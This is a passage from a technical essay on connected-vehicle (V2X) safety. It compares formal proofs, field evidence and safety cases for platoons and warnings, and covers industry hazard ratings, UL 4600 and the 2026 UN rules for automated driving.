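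A proof checker cannot prove that the code's model of the brakes is right. Both of Le Lann's gap formulas follow from the laws of motion, and a checker would accept a proof of either under that formula's assumptions. For a car certified to brake at 4 m/s² behind one certified at 9 m/s², the choice between a gap of 64.5 m and one of 102 m depends on how well the follower brakes on its present tyres, and someone has to measure that on the road.

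## Deciding what connected vehicles may rely on

On-board robotics, standard V2X and Le Lann's cohorts are hard to rank, because the evidence for each is of a different kind.

| | On-board robotics | Standard V2X | Cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers have proved | A car following another in its lane can always stop in time | Averages and probabilities for delays, some rules for joining a platoon, and safe following when messages are lost | Maximum delays within one lane, time to reach agreement, and safe gaps |
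| Main assumptions | Accurate sensors, and brakes within stated limits | Models of traffic and message loss, and honest senders | Few losses in a row, correct braking levels, at most one bad car in any three, no instant stops |
| Road experience | 271 million driverless miles by Waymo alone | Trials of warnings, and beacons from production cars | None reported |
| What happens when an assumption fails | The car may not brake for something it has not detected | A driver gets no warning, or a car in a close platoon hits the one ahead | The cohort splits, but cars 2 m apart may touch first, and weak brakes can cause a severe crash |

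Robotics has the strongest evidence, but its proofs cover following another car with accurate sensors, while its road record comes from Waymo's complete driving program, which nobody has proved safe.

The proof about lost messages in the V2X column is another exception to Le Lann's charge that V2X has no proofs. *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (Rodrigues da Silva and Lin, 2016) uses KeYmaera to check a cruise controller that measures the gap by radar and learns the front car's speed by radio. If a message does not arrive, the rear car must brake unless it would still be safe with the front car braking as hard as it can. For example, if the front car last reported 100 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s², then after one second without a message the rear car has to allow for the front car having slowed to 71 km/h.

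The proof holds however many messages are lost, but it assumes that any message that arrives does so within a known time, and that both cars have the same maximum braking. A receiver with an accurate clock can make the first assumption true by discarding messages with old timestamps. These then count as lost messages, which the proof already covers. The second assumption is harder to guarantee, as the cohorts showed.

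### Four roles for a message

Whether a radio needs a worst-case bound depends on how the receiving car uses the message. The uses below are ordered from least to most demanding.

| Role of the message | If it is lost | If it is late | If it is false | Is a worst-case bound necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning a driver | The driver relies on sight, as before | The driver has less time to react | The driver may brake for nothing | No |
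| Adding caution to an automated car | The car relies on its sensors, as before | The car slows down later | The car brakes for nothing | Not for delay, but false braking must be rare |
| Permitting a shorter gap | The car may be too close to stop | The same | The car may keep too short a gap | Yes, for the time it takes to notice silence and drop back |
| Replacing a sensor | The car has no information about the hazard | The car acts on an old position | The car may drive into the hazard | Yes, for delivery of the message itself |

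In the second role, a message can make the car slow down or leave more room, but never speed up or close the gap. So if the radio fails, the car returns to the sensor-based behaviour that its makers have already had to justify.

The third role reverses this. The two cars on the motorway need 14 m between them when they rely on sensors alone. If the radio lets the rear car follow at 10 m, losing the radio leaves it 4 m too close. The designer has to limit how long the car can stay at 10 m without messages, but doesn't have to guarantee that they arrive.

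A car turning left across a hidden lane illustrates the fourth role. If the car receives no messages from that lane, the lane may be empty, a message may have been lost, or an approaching car may have no radio. Even a perfect radio cannot rule out the last case, so the designer also needs to know that every vehicle in the lane is transmitting.

### Can warnings save lives without a bound?

Supporters of V2X can argue that warnings reduce crashes on average even if they sometimes fail. Suppose that a group of drivers would have 1,000 rear-end crashes a year without radio, and that timely warnings would prevent 30% of them. The drivers would have 270 fewer crashes if warnings arrived in time in 90% of these emergencies, and 150 fewer if they arrived in only half. A lost warning doesn't cause a crash, provided that drivers are as careful as they would have been without the radio.

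The official estimates of the benefit are very uncertain. In 2014 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that two junction warnings, one about crossing traffic and one about oncoming traffic during a left turn, would prevent 25,000 to 592,000 crashes and save 49 to 1,083 lives a year if every US vehicle had both. The top of each range is more than 20 times the bottom, and even 1,083 lives is less than 3% of the 40,901 deaths on US roads in 2023. Supporters sometimes say that V2X could "address" about 80% of crashes involving unimpaired drivers. That figure counts crashes of a type for which a warning might be useful, and most of them might still happen.

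Field trials have not counted prevented crashes either. In the Safety Pilot, a US government trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2012 and 2013, about 2,800 cars, trucks and buses carried radios. Most only transmitted, and a much smaller group also warned their drivers. If each vehicle drove 12,000 miles a year and crashed at the national rate, the 2,800 vehicles would have about 64 reported crashes a year, few of them involving two vehicles with radios. The trial could show that radios from different makers could read each other's messages and how drivers reacted to warnings, but it was far too small to measure an effect on crashes.

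The European project DRIVE C2X, which ended in 2014, tested V2X information on roads in several countries and estimated how the resulting changes in driving would affect safety. It estimated that if every car had the system, continuous display of the speed limit would reduce deaths by 23% and weather warnings by 6%. Neither function needs messages to arrive within a fraction of a second, so Le Lann's bounds hardly matter for the function with the largest estimated benefit.

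The best road evidence on emergency warnings comes from cars that use their own sensors. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared police-reported crashes of US cars with and without forward collision warning, and found that cars with the warning hit the vehicle ahead 27% less often. The reduction was 50% for cars that also braked automatically. People who pay for safety equipment may be more careful drivers, so the equipment may not account for all of the difference.

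A radio warning as effective as these would at first prevent far fewer crashes, because the car ahead also needs a radio. If one car in ten has one, an equipped driver gets a warning in at most a tenth of emergencies, which reduces that driver's rear-end crashes by at most 2.7% and those of all drivers by at most 0.27%. Many new cars already have radar warnings, so the radio would add even less, except where another vehicle blocks the radar's view.

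### When a warning makes things worse

The argument from averages depends on drivers staying as careful as before, and they may not. In an experiment with Munich taxis in the 1980s, observers found that drivers with antilock brakes drove more riskily than drivers without them, and the two groups had about the same number of accidents.

Suppose that drivers come to rely on the radio, and that this raises their chance of crashing by 50 percentage points in an emergency for which they get no warning. If warnings arrive in 90% of the 1,000 emergencies, they prevent 270 crashes and over-reliance causes 50, so there are 220 fewer crashes than without the radio. If warnings arrive in only half, they prevent 150 crashes and over-reliance causes 250, so there are 100 more. The radio reduces crashes only if warnings arrive in more than 62.5% of emergencies.

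Warnings are also missing when the other car has no radio, so over-reliance does the most damage in the early years, when few cars have one. But even this argument only supports requiring a high average delivery rate, not a worst-case bound on a warning.

False warnings can also cause crashes, because a driver who brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. If one false warning in 1,000 causes a crash, 220,000 false warnings a year would cancel the benefit of the 90% system. Designers therefore have to measure false warnings as carefully as missed ones, and a bound on delay does not reduce them.

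### How the industry rates the hazards

In *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications* (2021), the 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), which promotes cellular V2X, applied ISO 26262 to an emergency brake warning on a busy highway. In the main example, a fault makes a vehicle report emergency braking when something less serious has happened. The driver behind brakes hard, and a third car, which has no V2X radio, hits the second from behind.

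| Hazard | Rating |
|---|---|
| False message, and a driver brakes | at least ASIL B |
| False message, and the car brakes by itself | at least ASIL C |
| Missed message, so the car brakes too late | from ordinary quality management to ASIL B |

The rating rises one level when the car brakes by itself because fewer people can avoid the crash. The lower rating for a missed message fits the view that a driver who gets no warning can still see the road. That lower rating would not suit a platoon with short gaps, where a missed message can be the more dangerous fault.

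5GAA also came close to Le Lann's view, concluding in 2021 that "current V2X systems cannot implement safety-critical functions", because the signals are not designed to meet safety requirements. A beacon includes an estimate of how accurate its data are, but the receiver cannot determine how likely that estimate is to be wrong.

Part of the difficulty is that ISO 26262 assumes the largest system to be made safe is one vehicle, with one manufacturer responsible for it. A brake warning involves two vehicles, often from different makers, and 5GAA thought that their engineers would probably assign it different integrity levels if they worked separately. An industry body could set the levels for everyone, but that would take a long time. Alternatively, each sender could state the level its data meet, and the receiver could decide what to do with them. That would be quicker, but vehicles might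 not work together as well.

The radio link may not have to meet the same standard as the cars. Under IEC 61508, engineers may certify the whole link, or may treat it as untrusted and have certified equipment at each end detect its errors. 5GAA prefers the second option for cellular networks because the first is expensive. According to its analysis, the counters, timestamps, sender identities and signatures already in V2X messages are enough to detect loss, delay and corruption. Detection doesn't recover a lost brake warning, so this approach works only if the car can act safely without it.

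A receiver could also wait for its radar or lidar to confirm a warning before acting on it. That would prevent many false alarms, but it would remove radio's main advantage, which is warning of hazards the sensors cannot see. 5GAA's other suggestions avoid this problem. The receiver could look for matching messages from other vehicles, or the sender could have a small, separate monitor with its own accelerometer that blocks a brake warning if the car is not braking hard.

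### Mutual trust

5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) considers what information a receiver would need before using another vehicle's data in a safety function. A signature identifies the sender but does not show how good its sensors are. For instance, a car may have a radar optimised for cruise control, which mainly needs to detect speeds along the lane. A receiver that used the same data for lane keeping might have no information about the radar's blind spots at the sides.

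The proposal divides this evidence by how quickly it changes:

- Fixed facts, such as sensor types and the integrity level of the equipment, would go into a certificate that an authority issues when it approves the vehicle model.
- Slower changes would trigger a special message, for example when the sender leaves the conditions its makers designed it for.
- Fast-changing facts, such as the current accuracy of a position or the health of a component, would accompany the data.

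This is more general than Le Lann's braking certificate and deals with some of its weaknesses, because a car could report a fault that has developed since approval. But the receiver would still depend on the sender to detect the fault.

5GAA also identifies practical obstacles. A full description of a vehicle's sensors and operating conditions could be far larger than the data it accompanies, and could reveal the owner's identity or the maker's trade secrets. Makers may also refuse liability for what another company's car does with their data. Sending only a standard class or certificate would reduce the size and disclosure problems, but as of 2025 the necessary standards did not exist, and many organisations would have to agree on the classes and on who issues the certificates.

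### Falling back when the link degrades

A car that cannot always rely on its radio can still use it when it works. The European research project KARYON developed this idea between 2011 and 2014. In CORDIS's *Safe, affordable technology opens the way to automated transport*, the project's coordinator, António Casimiro, describes a component called the safety kernel. Each way of driving, such as following closely by radio, has a list of assumptions, such as a maximum message delay. The kernel continually checks these assumptions. When one fails, the kernel switches the car to a way of driving that does not depend on that assumption, with a larger gap or a lower speed. If the radio fails completely, the car drives on its own sensors.

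Casimiro expected this to reduce costs, since the radio would need no safety certification and some other parts could have a lower integrity level. The kernel and the final fallback would still have to be dependable. *A kernel-based architecture for safe cooperative vehicular functions* (2014) presents the design as an alternative to restricting performance or paying for enough resources to handle every worst case.

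The designer must choose how many missing messages should trigger the fallback. The next table assumes ten messages a second, each with an independent 1% chance of being lost.

| Missing messages in a row | Time since the last message | Distance at 100 km/h | Average time between fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 2.8 m | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 5.6 m | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 8.3 m | 28 hours |

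Passengers would not tolerate a car that drops back every ten seconds, but waiting for three missing messages uses up most of a 10 m gap. Real message losses come in bursts, so the second and third rules would trigger more often than the table shows.

As in the merge, dropping back takes time, here about half a second of braking at 2 m/s² from a 10 m gap. A kernel therefore limits how long the car is exposed to hard braking ahead, but the designer still has to show that this time is short enough.

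There is little evidence that kernels work in practice. *Vehicular coordination via a safety kernel in the gulliver test-bed* (2014) demonstrated one on small model vehicles. When the KARYON project ended, its researchers had not tried the kernel on public roads, and Casimiro was looking for partners in the car industry to develop it further.

### A safety case for a platoon

A safety case shows how proofs, simulations and tests together support a claim. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that it cover at least what the system is and where it will operate, how trustworthy the system must be, whether it meets that standard at launch, and whether it will still meet it as conditions and threats change.

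The numbers in this example are invented. A platoon drives at 100 km/h with 10 m gaps, and the cars send messages every 0.02 seconds. Their computers and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond to a message, while a car using only its sensors takes 0.5 seconds to respond.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Late or weak braking causes no more than one collision in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour) |
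| Argument | The cars cannot collide while the assumptions hold, and the assumptions fail rarely enough |
| Proof | A follower that starts braking within 0.35 seconds stops in time, if it brakes at least as hard as the car ahead |
| Simulation | Engineers break each assumption on purpose, with longer silences, weaker brakes and false messages |
| Road data | How often the link goes silent for more than 0.15 seconds, how often cars brake hard, and how strong their brakes are |
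| Monitored assumptions | Each car checks its link, radar and brakes, and drops back if one is doubtful |

The proof is simple, since a car travels 9.7 m in 0.35 seconds. Most of the work is showing that its assumptions hold often enough.

Suppose that the designer gives half of the permitted failures to the radio and half to the brakes. After a silence of 0.15 seconds, the follower takes about 0.47 seconds to drop back, so it is exposed for 0.62 seconds. If long silences and hard braking each occur once in 100 hours, independently, the rate is:

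1/100 × 1/100 × 0.62/3,600 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is more than three times the radio's share. To meet that share, the radio must have a long silence no more than once in about 350 hours. About 1,050 hours of driving without a long silence would show this with 95% confidence, which is an easy test.

But the calculation assumes that silences and hard braking are unrelated, and many cars transmitting at once may cause a silence. Without that assumption, the designer has to show directly that the link to the following car fails in no more than one in 2 million hard-braking events. That would take 6 million events without a failure, or 600 million hours of driving. Bloomfield and colleagues advise designers not to assume independence and to estimate the dependence from experiments where possible. Engineers could fill a test track with transmitting cars and have them all brake together. This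 would not confirm a rate of one in 2 million, but it could quickly reveal a strong dependence.

The same limit of one in 2 million applies to the brakes, but there is no equivalent of the easy test for them. Allowing for a follower whose brakes are 0.5 m/s² weaker than the car ahead's would add 3.2 m to the gap. A reviewer should reject the claim as it stands. The designer could lengthen the gap, or claim only that collisions will rarely be severe, since the radar would limit the relative speed at impact to about 14 km/h if the link alone failed.

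### UL 4600

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Koopman was its main author. Developers who follow it must state their safety claims, support them with arguments and evidence, and have an independent assessor examine the result. Much of the text lists hazards and mistakes to consider, so that a developer who leaves something out has to explain why.

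The standard sets no crash rate and prescribes no technology or test, so a developer may use formal proof but does not have to. It does require safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true once the product is in use. For the platoon, one indicator could be the number of silences longer than 0.15 seconds. If they occurred once in 100 hours instead of once in 350, the operator would know before any cars collided that the safety case had failed.

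This flexibility suits new technology, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgment. Two developers could both comply with UL 4600 while claiming very different levels of safety. An assessor who did not ask whether silences and hard braking are related might accept the easy calculation above.

### What regulators now require

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules take two legal forms because countries approve vehicles differently. In Europe, an authority approves a model before the maker can sell it, while in the United States makers certify their own vehicles.

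For countries that use prior approval, the rules are a draft UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) likewise gives January 2027 as the starting date. The rules also take the form of a Global Technical Regulation, which each participating country considers adopting into its own law.

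The law firm Sidley described a draft of the global regulation in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must support the case with simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulation is credible. After launch, they must monitor the vehicles, record safety data and report dangerous events. UN News reports that an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

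Le Lann would find some of this familiar, particularly the demand for credible simulation. But the draft sets no numerical performance limits and does not require a worst-case proof. In practice, manufacturers have to show that the remaining risk is reasonable, which is weaker than the absolute guarantee suggested by the draft's wording that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation.

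The rules also leave open how far a car may depend on its radio. According to another GlobalAutoRegs page, the UN working group in May 2026 listed connectivity among the subjects the original versions did not address. ERTICO, a European partnership that promotes connected transport, argues in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) that the monitoring and reporting requirements make fast, robust V2X critical. That goes too far, since a car can report a dangerous event hours later over an ordinary mobile connection. A manufacturer whose car depends on V2X to avoid a collision will have to justify that dependence in its safety case, with no specific UN requirements for the radio to follow.

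In March 2026, the United States had no federal regulation for automated driving, and Sidley wrote that the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules. NHTSA has studied how 81 existing vehicle standards could apply to automated designs. China helped write the global regulation and is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). These standards will cover both cars that can ask a driver to take over and cars that need no driver in the conditions they are designed for.

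### V2X on the road

Governments have had more trouble agreeing on V2X. NHTSA proposed requiring radios in new US cars in 2017 but withdrew the proposal in 2023. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission gave 45 of the 75 MHz reserved for V2X to Wi-Fi and similar uses, and assigned the other 30 MHz to the cellular family. With less spectrum, there is more competition for the channel, so any delay target is harder to meet in heavy traffic. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation published a plan to cover the whole national highway system with V2X by 2036, but roadside radios are of little use until cars can receive their signals.

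In 2019, EU member states blocked a European Commission proposal that would have favoured the Wi-Fi family. Carmakers in Europe can therefore choose whether to install V2X and which family to use. Volkswagen has fitted Wi-Fi-based radios to production models since the eighth-generation Golf, mainly to warn drivers of local hazards, the least demanding of the four roles.

China chose cellular V2X and has linked it more closely to public infrastructure. In 2024 the government selected 20 cities and groups of cities for trials that connect vehicles with roadside equipment and cloud computers. Le Lann's principles exclude such equipment from life-critical functions. During an outage, a car can continue on its own sensors if it uses this equipment only for warnings or extra caution, but not if the equipment has replaced one of its sensors.
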